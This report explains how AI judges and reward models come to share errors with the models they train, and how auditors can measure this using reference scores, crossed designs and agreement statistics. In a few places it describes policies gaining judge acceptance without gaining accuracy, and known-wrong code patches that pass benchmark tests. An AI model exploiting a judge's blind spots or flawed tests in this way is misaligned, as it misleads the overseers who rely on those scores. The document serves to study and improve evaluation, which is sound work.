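# Shared errors between AI judges and the models they train: how to detect and measure them

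## How a judge and a policy come to share errors, and why agreement then misleads

LLM-as-a-judge means using one large language model (LLM) to evaluate what another model has written. The judge reads a question and an answer, often with a scoring rubric, and returns a score, a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a choice between two answers. Developers turned to LLM judges because expert graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to correctness. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used an LLM judge in medicine alone. Where those studies compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied considerably by task. The review also warns that a judge may share failure modes with the model it evaluates.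 Such failures are hard to catch because the judge gives the wrong answer a high score.

### Policies, judges and rewards

The policy is the model whose answers the judge scores, whether it is still in training or only being evaluated. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text. The reward is the number that training tries to raise. A reference is a measure that deserves more trust than the judge, such as an answer key, a test that runs the code, or human experts who do not know which model wrote each answer. People mostly use judges when a reference is missing or too expensive to apply to every answer.

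AI feedback reaches a policy in several ways. The most direct is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which a stronger model writes answers and the policy learns to reproduce them. In preference training, a judge picks the better of two answers, and an algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, the judge scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer is often a reward model, a language model that developers have trained further, usually on human choices between pairs of answers, to output a single number. In this report, "judge" includes reward models.

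Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows how directly the judge's verdicts enter training. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in the original work. The judge scores each, and the algorithm turns the scores into "advantages":

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

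Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits that keep each update small and the policy close to an earlier version of itself. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

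Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a question, and the judge gives each a reward of 1 for accept or 0 for reject. The judge accepts both of the right answers and one of the six wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.29, including the wrong one, and each rejected answer gets −0.77. On a harder question, where the judge accepts only one answer in eight, that answer gets +2.65, so if it is wrong, the error is reinforced even more strongly. If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the learning signal vanishes, which *RePO* (2025) points out happens in any group with equal rewards. A judge's mistake therefore steers the policy when it applies to only some of the answers in a group.

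### Three distortions under one name

Discussions of biased judges often conflate self-preference, family preference and shared blind spots. The first two depend on which model wrote the answer. Self-preference means that a judge scores its own answers higher than their quality justifies. High scores alone don't show this, since a strong model may score its own answers highly because they are good. Family preference is the same bias toward answers from the judge's model family, meaning models from one developer's line with common pretraining or base weights.

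A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the policy makes and the judge fails to mark down, whoever wrote the answer. For example, a policy might tend to compute compound interest as if it were simple interest, and the judge might have the same tendency. The judge would then pass the mistake whether it came from the policy, an unrelated model or a student, so comparing its verdicts across authors would show no favoritism.

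There is decent evidence that author effects exist and that family preference does not reduce to self-preference. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families of open-weight models, in a design where no judge ever saw its own answers. Answers from a given family still got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of that family than from the other judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the two effects separately and got a patchier picture: GPT and Claude judges scored other models in their families higher, Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. (Llama also had the smallest lift in the work of Awuni and colleagues.)

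Self-preference and blind spots are hard to tell apart in data. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether six models accepted their own wrong answers to medical questions about images more readily than other models' wrong answers. All six did, even after the analysis adjusted for each model's general leniency. Either self-preference or a blind spot covering a model's typical errors would produce this result, and the paper allows for both. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides slight evidence for a blind spot. It found that judges accepted a policy's wrong solutions more often when their own solutions resembled the policy's more closely. Self-preference cannot account for this because the comparison covered only pairs of different models. A cleaner test would put the same mistake into another model's words and check whether the judge still accepts it.

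This distinction determines which fix can work. Replacing the judge with one from a family unrelated to the policy's removes self-preference and family preference between the two, but it doesn't remove errors that both families make.

### Where the overlap comes from

The most direct source of shared errors is shared base weights. Developers usually make a judge by adapting a pretrained model, and the policy may come from the same one. In *DeepSeekMath*, the initial reward model and the model that became the policy both started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B.

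*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives an argument for why sharing a base model should raise the rate of joint failure. Suppose that models fine-tuned from half of all possible base models get a given question wrong 50% of the time, while models fine-tuned from the other half get it wrong 10% of the time. Two models with separately drawn bases each fail 30% of the time on average, and both fail together 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time. If they share a base, the joint rate is the average of 0.50² and 0.10², which is 13%. The excess comes from the variation between base models and grows with it. Repeating only the fine-tuning will not generally fix a weakness that came from the base model. The argument covers two models failing on the same question, which is weaker than one accepting the other's wrong answer, but a judge that would get the question wrong itself is poorly equipped to reject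 the policy's wrong answer.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a base model survives in a judge by testing ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama (from Meta) or Gemma (from Google). Each model scored every token, or word piece, in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then used word lists from psychology to compare two groups of values, agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negatively worded prompts, such as those about "the worst thing ever", as expected if it reflects values rather than a tendency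 to score certain words highly whatever the question. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, was 0.40 to 0.43).

The same split appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any reward training. To rule out differences between developers, Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both base models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first, then leveled off about a third of the way through training without closing. With a second data set, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

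The experiment shows that the influence of the starting weights can persist through a large amount of the training meant to turn them into a measure of human preference. Because the comparison was controlled, these differences can be attributed to the base model. But they are differences of taste in one-word answers, and an answer such as "love" is not an error. The experiment therefore does not show that a judge and a policy with a common base make the same mistakes in arithmetic or medicine.

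Common pretraining data is a second source of shared errors, but its effect is much harder to isolate. Models from different companies share no weights but were trained on much of the same public internet text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind missed in the same direction on the same forecasting questions. It lists overlapping data, similar preference training and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not separate their effects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models with the same provider or base architecture, but also between accurate models that shared neither. Most developers do not publish their training data, so its role is still more a plausible guess than a result.

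### Preference leakage

Models also come to resemble each other by training on one another's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the judge is the model that wrote a policy's training data, or a relative of that model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting policies against each other on two public benchmarks.

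One comparison shows how the preference leakage score works. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the GPT-4o-trained Mistral had a win rate of 55.1% against the Gemini-trained one when GPT-4o was the judge, and 36.8% when Gemini was. Both judged the same answers, so the 18.3-point difference comes from the judges. The win rate GPT-4o gave the model it trained was 19.9% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average of 45.95%. The win rate Gemini gave the model it trained was 16.9% higher than their average of 54.05% for that model. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. On the other benchmark, Arena-Hard, it was 28.7%.

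The score shrank as the relation between the data generator and the judge grew more distant. These are averages over the two benchmarks for the GPT and Gemini pair with Mistral as the policy:

| Relation of data generator to judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator itself trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
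| Same family, same series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The two middle rows are surprising because the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model to a new policy with little loss. The last row needs some caution because the judges from a different series were also older and weaker, and a noisier judge would show any preference less strongly.

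Most of the leakage seems to have come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it nearly as much. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions. The judges could not knowingly identify their students' answers (GPT-4o was right 52% of the time in pairs, about chance), yet a small text classifier told the three groups of answers apart 82% of the time. The training method also mattered, as the score was 5.2% when the large models supplied only preferences between answers, through DPO.

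Preference leakage therefore resembles family preference, because the policy has learned to write like a member of the judge's family even though it isn't one. A model's outputs may also pass on traits other than style. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model picked up a trait from another model's number sequences, though the paper disputes how general the effect is.

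The score is limited because it compares judges only with each other, not with the truth. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was near zero (−0.1% with Mistral, 1.7% with Qwen). This could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or equally that the two judges have similar preferences and favored both students alike.

### The judge-truth gap

To see what shared errors do to a reported score, it helps to count. An accepted answer is either a right one that the judge recognized or a wrong one that it let through. The false-reject rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. So:

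acceptance rate = accuracy × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate

Subtracting the true accuracy from both sides leaves what Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls the judge–truth gap:

judge-truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × false-reject rate

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers. Only the number of wrong answers the judge accepts varies.

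| | Judge accepts 20% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 60% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Reported accuracy | 69% | 81% |
| Judge-truth gap | −1 point | +11 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 13 | 25 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9% | 22% |

The judge got 13 verdicts wrong, but seven errors went in one direction and six in the other, so they almost cancel and the 69% makes the judge look nearly perfect. A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good.

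Whether the two kinds of mistake cancel also depends on the policy's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that they balance when accuracy equals the false-accept rate divided by the sum of both error rates. In the example, this balance point is 67% for the stricter judge, close to the policy's 70%, and 86% for the more lenient one. A judge overstates the accuracy of policies below its balance point and understates the accuracy of those above it, which compresses the differences between policies. Ten points of real improvement show up as seven with the stricter judge and only three with the lenient one. The overstatement can never exceed 1 − accuracy, or 30 points here, and Zhou concludes that policies with low accuracy are therefore the most exposed.

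A judge's false-accept rate can't be measured once and then subtracted for every policy, because it depends on how many of a policy's errors fall in the judge's blind spot. Imagine a judge that accepts every wrong answer inside its blind spot and rejects every other wrong answer. Two policies each get 30 of 100 answers wrong. The policy from an unrelated line might have 6 of those wrong answers in the blind spot, and the policy with the same base model as the judge might have 18. The false-accept rate is then 20% for the first policy and 60% for the second, and the judge's scores differ by 12 points even though the policies are equally accurate. This is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of judge error rates for several models without a justification. Training can cause the same shift within a single policy if it makes errors inside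 the blind spot more common, and Zhou found acceptance rising in this way while accuracy did not change.

False accepts seem to be the larger problem, at least for some judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted.

### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

Without a reference, people tend to check a judge by asking whether its verdicts repeat and whether other judges agree. These checks test whether the measurement comes out the same again (reliability), but not whether it measures what it is meant to measure (validity). A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, even though every reading is wrong.

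In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when they should and keep them when they should not. The judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording or layout, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed what the claim asserted, for instance by dropping a hedge or extending a result from one river basin to all of them, so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators decided which edits were which. When seven judges were compared at a similar level of stability, they kept the verdict in 94.5% of the cases where they should have, but changed it in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have. A test of consistency alone would therefore have rated these judges highly. The exact figures come from one rather subtle task, and judges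 may do better on cruder errors.

Agreement between judges misleads in a similar way, as the invented example shows. Suppose we add a second judge with the same error rates as the lenient one. If the two make their mistakes independently, they agree on 73 of the 100 answers in expectation, and 16% of the answers that both accept are wrong. If they make the same mistakes on the same answers, they agree on all 100, and 22% of the answers that both accept are wrong. That is the same percentage as for one judge alone, so the second judge adds nothing even though agreement is at its highest. Real panels fall between these two cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that one panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

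Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", a separate class of automated judge, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible reasons include shared training data, all the judges reading the rubric too literally, and unstated conventions among the human raters, but the data were not enough to distinguish between these. The last possibility means that when judges agree with each other but not with the reference labels, the labels may be at fault.

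The usual safeguards are to add judges, report how much they agree and reverse the order of the answers. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), these address variation among judges but not a bias that all of them share. In that study, the judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the raw length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human ratings of the same samples. Only the human ratings revealed that the judges were largely measuring length.

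## Choosing a reference and collecting the data

Judges that share an error agree with one another when they make it, so the auditor starts by choosing a reference measure from outside the models. The auditor then samples answers from at least two policies of different families and has every judge score all of them. The judges aren't told which policy wrote each answer, they see pairs of answers in both orders, and they repeat some of the judgments.

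A hypothetical audit illustrates the steps. Policy P and judge A come from one model family, and policy Q and judge B come from another. Both policies answer the same 100 questions about personal finance, such as what a loan will cost in total. Four experts score all 200 answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which model wrote them. The mean of the experts' scores for each answer is the reference. Both judges use the same scale and written criteria as the experts.

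### Answer keys, tests and experts

An answer key is usually the cheapest reference. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the stored one, so fluent writing doesn't affect the result. The program's usual error is to reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognized only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On more varied questions, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that three common checkers recognized between 35% and 58% of correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Checkers had rejected these mainly because of differences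 in language, format and notation.

This fault makes a judge look more lenient than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, but the key marks only 63 of them as right. A judge that makes no mistakes accepts all 70, so the audit counts 7 of the 37 answers that the key marked wrong as false accepts, a rate of 19%. A person should therefore reread the answers on which the judge and the key disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, since both may have rejected the same valid answer. The key's own answers can also be wrong, as Gupta and Joshi report for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

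Tests that run the code tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Adding tests helps, but stricter tests can also reject correct programs. For another benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those accepted samples were wrong. Tests written by language models were worse still. In one set, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct patch. Such tests are also a poor choice for this kind of audit, because a test written by a model related to the judge may contain the same misunderstanding that the audit is meant to detect.

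Experts can score answers that no key or test covers, such as advice on whether to take a loan, but they disagree a lot. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the grades fell within a point of that exam's mean. If the experts' errors are independent, averaging four experts' scores halves the noise. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all four make, so "true quality" in an audit always means quality as the reference measures it.

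The experts also need to be blinded. Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 45 solutions without knowing its origin. The person who wrote the exam task also graded each solution, but they left that grade out of their agreement figures because the task writer knew the intended solution.

### Why every judge scores every answer

In a crossed design, every judge scores answers from every policy. A judge's general leniency then raises all the policies' average scores equally and cancels out when the auditor compares them, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows for the corresponding analysis of variance. If judge A scored only policy P's answers and judge B only policy Q's, a higher average for P could mean that its answers were better or that judge A was more lenient.

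A single judge cannot provide this information, no matter how many answers it scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about KR-20, a traditional reliability coefficient for yes/no items. With one judge and one prompt, the data contain no variation between scorers, so KR-20 may describe the set of answers while appearing to describe the judge.

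Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out how much this limits a benchmark, using 350,000 judgments by nine judges. Reliability here means the share of variation in the average scores that reflects differences between the systems under test, as opposed to accidents of the questions, judges and runs. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of one judge approaches a ceiling:

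ceiling = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance from judges treating particular systems differently)

The formula for the ceiling does not include the number of questions. Using more questions averages out the random variation in which ones were chosen, but it does not reduce a judge's bias for or against a particular system. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for the full panel and 0.80 for the six current models in it. Adding a second judge raises the ceiling but does not reveal errors that all the judges share, because the analysis counts those errors as real differences between systems or as part of the overall average.

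### Hiding authors, swapping orders, repeating scores

Judges score work differently when told who produced it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, which left no writing style to recognize, and the same models judged the sets on a 7-point scale. For the labeling test, the researchers paired sets of similar quality and told the judge that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Sets labeled as the judge's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than sets labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

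*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and 13 AI models received literary passages with true labels, false labels or none. Both groups were biased against work labeled as AI-generated, the models more strongly. The auditor therefore removes model names from the answers, including any that a policy mentions in its own text. A judge may still respond to familiar wording, but that response is part of what the audit should measure.

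The order in which a judge sees two answers can affect which one it picks. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. In the crossed panel of Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random inconsistency alone cannot explain that rate, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, independently, changes its choice with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. The Gemma judge's choice changed on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

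The remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. A judge that always picks the first answer then gives each side half a win. However, averaging also turns a real but weak preference into a tie. Awuni and colleagues measured a family preference of 21.1 points among pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, against 6.7 over all pairs. The larger figure suggests that order effects can hide a good deal of favoritism, but it is not a corrected estimate, because it comes from a selected subset with a different mix of judges.

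Running each judge several times on the same items separates its noise from its consistent judgments. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) recommends at least three runs, which is a reasonable minimum. Each run has to produce a new reply. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the byte, which made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty replies because their output limit left no room for reasoning, and they dropped out of the panel without any warning.

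*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between repeated runs generalizes only to the one prompt and one model used. To find out whether a result depends on how the criteria are worded, the auditor has to vary the wording too.

In the invented audit, judges A and B each score all 200 answers once, and 40 of them twice more, for 560 scores in total. They also compare P's and Q's answers to each question in both orders, which adds 400 verdicts. The experts contribute 800 scores, which are the expensive part. The number of trusted scores an audit needs depends on how precise its correction must be.

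### The five parts of a score

A simple model treats each score as a sum:

score = true quality + error common to all judges + the judge's general leniency + the judge's extra credit for this policy + noise

Leniency is how far a judge's scores are above or below the average judge's. Extra credit is what a judge adds to one policy's scores beyond what it adds to those of unrelated policies, so it includes both self-preference and family preference. The judges' shared error may be large for some answers and zero for others. For example, if both judges overlook the mistake of using simple interest for a loan that charges compound interest, they both give every answer with that mistake several points too many.

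Suppose the audit produces these mean scores:

| Scored by | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Judge A (P's family) | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Judge B (Q's family) | 6.7 | 7.6 |

Judge A narrowly prefers P, although the experts rate Q half a point higher. Judge B gets the order right but exaggerates the difference. Different comparisons cancel different parts of the score:

| Comparison | What cancels | What remains | Result |
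|---|---|---|---|
| A's score for P minus A's score for Q | A's leniency | Quality difference, A's extra credit for P, any difference in common error | 7.5 − 7.4 = 0.1 |
| A's score for P minus B's score for P | Quality, common error | Difference in leniency, A's extra credit for P | 7.5 − 6.7 = 0.8 |
| A's gap between P and Q minus B's gap | Quality, common error, leniency | A's extra credit for P plus B's for Q | 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1.0 |
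| Judge minus experts, averaged over A on Q and B on P | Quality, leniency | Common error | (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.8 |
| One judge's repeated scores for one answer | Everything except noise | Noise | Spread of the repeats |

A second judge can reveal extra credit for a policy without any reference, as in the third comparison. The fourth comparison needs the experts because only an outside reference can reveal an error common to all judges. If a further error raised every judge score by two points, comparisons between judges would give the same results as before, and only the gap between the judges' scores and the experts' scores would grow.

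The two judges' scores alone don't show how the 1.0 point of extra credit divides between them, but expert scores can help. Judge A scores P 1.5 points higher than the experts do and Q 0.9 points higher, which suggests 0.6 points of extra credit from judge A. The same subtraction gives 0.4 for judge B. This assumes that the error common to both judges is equally large for both policies. If P makes more of the mistakes that both judges overlook, the estimate is too high for judge A and too low for judge B, though the total is still right. Adding a judge from a third family avoids this problem, because A's gap between P and Q can then be compared with the gap from a judge that has no tie to either policy.

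Awuni and colleagues show that the first comparison can mislead when used alone. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4). But Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the panel and Yi the weakest. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points. They did not need to subtract leniency, because in a choice between two answers every judge awards the same number of wins.

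The five-part model assumes that one extra point of quality raises every judge's score by one point. If a judge compresses its scores so that a real difference of one point becomes half a point, the model wrongly counts the missing half point as extra credit to the weaker policy. *Play Favorites* avoids this assumption by using human scores as the measure of quality and multiplying them by a separate slope for each judge. It also includes terms for leniency, self-preference and family preference.

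### What agreement coefficients conceal

Most studies summarize how well a judge matches its reference in one number. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict, but it can be high even for a useless judge. In an example from *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), only 10 of 100 answers meet a criterion, so a judge that always says no agrees with the reference 90% of the time.

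Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judge achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as now. The judge that always answers no has a kappa of 0. The more lenient judge in the earlier example of reported accuracy accepts 63 of 70 right answers and 18 of 30 wrong ones, so it agrees with the truth on 75 of 100. It accepts 81 answers in all, so chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19, or about 62%, and kappa is 0.34.

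Kappa doesn't distinguish false accepts from false rejects. This judge made 18 false accepts and 7 false rejects. If those two numbers were swapped, with the same 63 joint acceptances and 12 joint rejections, percent agreement and kappa would not change. The difference matters for a judge that supplies rewards in training, so an audit has to publish all four counts. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Norman and colleagues report that the standard loading program for the RewardBench data set put the better answer first in every pair. The correct label was therefore always "A", and kappa was zero for every judge. When the researchers randomized the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

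Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of these measures so far, with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, percent agreement with human preferences exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance alone cannot explain it. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second better, tie), 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentage leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the two numbers describe different sets of items, and kappa may be lower partly because the judges handled ties badly.

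The finding in the study's title is better supported. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it saw the same pairs (a test-retest reliability of 0.992), yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a milder form of the same bias. Rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record correctness instead of taste. Norman and colleagues therefore advise testing a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind.

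Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea of kappa to any number of raters and to graded scales, where 7 versus 8 should count as a smaller disagreement than 2 versus 8. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. When nearly all items get the same score, expected disagreement is tiny and a few differences lower alpha sharply. In *Play Favorites*, all three human raters agreed on 81% of the ratings, yet alpha averaged only 0.28, so neither figure alone fairly describes how well they agreed.

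Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores constant differences, so adding two points to all of judge A's scores would not change its correlation with the experts. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that is always 0.3 points too harsh on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with humans could be 0.95 while its kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.45. Of the 54 judges they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with the human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with one another. To see how far apart individual scores are, an auditor needs the differences between them and the limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of those differences.

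Reporting many coefficients together may add nothing. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal on yes/no verdicts, so three high values are one piece of evidence. Kappa differs from them only when the judge and the reference accept at different rates, and then it is closer to zero. If the judge can also answer "cannot assess", researchers can leave those items out, count them as rejections or treat them as a third verdict. These choices measure different things, and papers seldom state which one they use.

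### When pooling hides disagreement among humans

Studies usually combine several human ratings into one label, such as the median, and treat it as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects comparisons between judges and people by reanalyzing three software benchmarks: 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 descriptions of code changes with six ratings each, and 124 code snippets that nine students had rated for readability. The human raters often disagreed. When they rated whether a description explained the reason for a change, half of the items had ratings at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

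Pooling favors the judge because it is compared with a median that smooths out individual quirks, while each human is compared with other single, noisy humans. On readability, the best judge from the original study had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label, against 0.23 among the human raters, so it seemed to beat them. He and colleagues made the comparison fair by comparing each rater with the median of the others, which raised the human alpha to 0.40. Across all three benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall, though on readability the difference was within sampling error. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

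Looking only at disputed items also makes a judge look misleadingly good compared with human raters. On the code summaries whose three raters all disagreed about content, GPT-4-turbo reached an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the pooled label, while the human figure was near zero. But the researchers had used these same human ratings, and not the judge's scores, to select the disputed items, which guarantees low agreement among the raters. To test whether this explained the result, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and let the other two define which items were disputed. That rater led the other two by 0.39 to 0.48, similar to GPT-4-turbo's original lead of 0.43.

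All of these checks require the individual ratings, so a data set that keeps only the pooled label can't support them. The researchers estimate that the held-out comparison also needs at least four raters to smooth the label effectively. The invented audit therefore has four experts and keeps their scores separate.

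## Comparing judge scores with the reference: Bland-Altman analysis

Bland-Altman analysis compares two ways of measuring the same thing by how much their results differ on each item. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman developed it for medicine, where doctors often want to replace an awkward instrument with a convenient one and need to know how much the readings may differ. An auditor who wants to replace experts with an AI judge likewise needs to know how much their scores may differ.

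Studies of judges mostly report correlations instead of Bland-Altman analyses. Among the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 gave a correlation between judge and expert scores, with a median of 0.69 (range 0.40 to 0.94). Because correlation ignores constant differences, these figures don't measure how far apart the scores were.

### Why a high correlation can hide poor agreement

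*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) shows that two methods can correlate highly without being interchangeable. Bland measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, using a standard flow meter and a smaller version of it. The readings from the two meters correlated at 0.94. Most readings were between 400 and 500 liters per minute, but the two readings for one person could differ by nearly 80 in either direction, which is too much for clinical use.

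Correlation is perfect when the points lie on any straight line, so a judge that gave every answer exactly half the experts' score would have a correlation of 1. Correlation also depends on how varied the items are. In the flow-meter data, it was 0.94 overall but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 and 0.90 for those above, even though the meters did not agree better on the whole group than on each half. An auditor could therefore raise a judge's correlation by adding some very bad answers to the sample. Conversely, in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges' scores on math answers had correlations of 0.00 and −0.04 with human scores, probably because both judges gave nearly full marks to most answers and left little variation to correlate.

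The judge comparison in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) shows that the more strongly correlated pair of judges can have the larger gap in average scores. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.895 over 595 items, but DeepSeek v3.2's scores were 0.122 lower on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.090. If those differences were roughly normal, Gemini gave the higher score on about nine items in ten. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 had a lower correlation, 0.820, but almost identical average scores.

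### The bias and the limits of agreement

For each answer, the auditor subtracts the reference score from the judge's score. The mean of these differences is the bias, which is positive if the judge is more lenient than the reference. Their standard deviation (SD) describes how much the difference varies from one answer to the next. Together they give the limits of agreement:

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

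About 95% of the differences should lie between these limits if the differences follow a normal distribution. The scores themselves don't have to.

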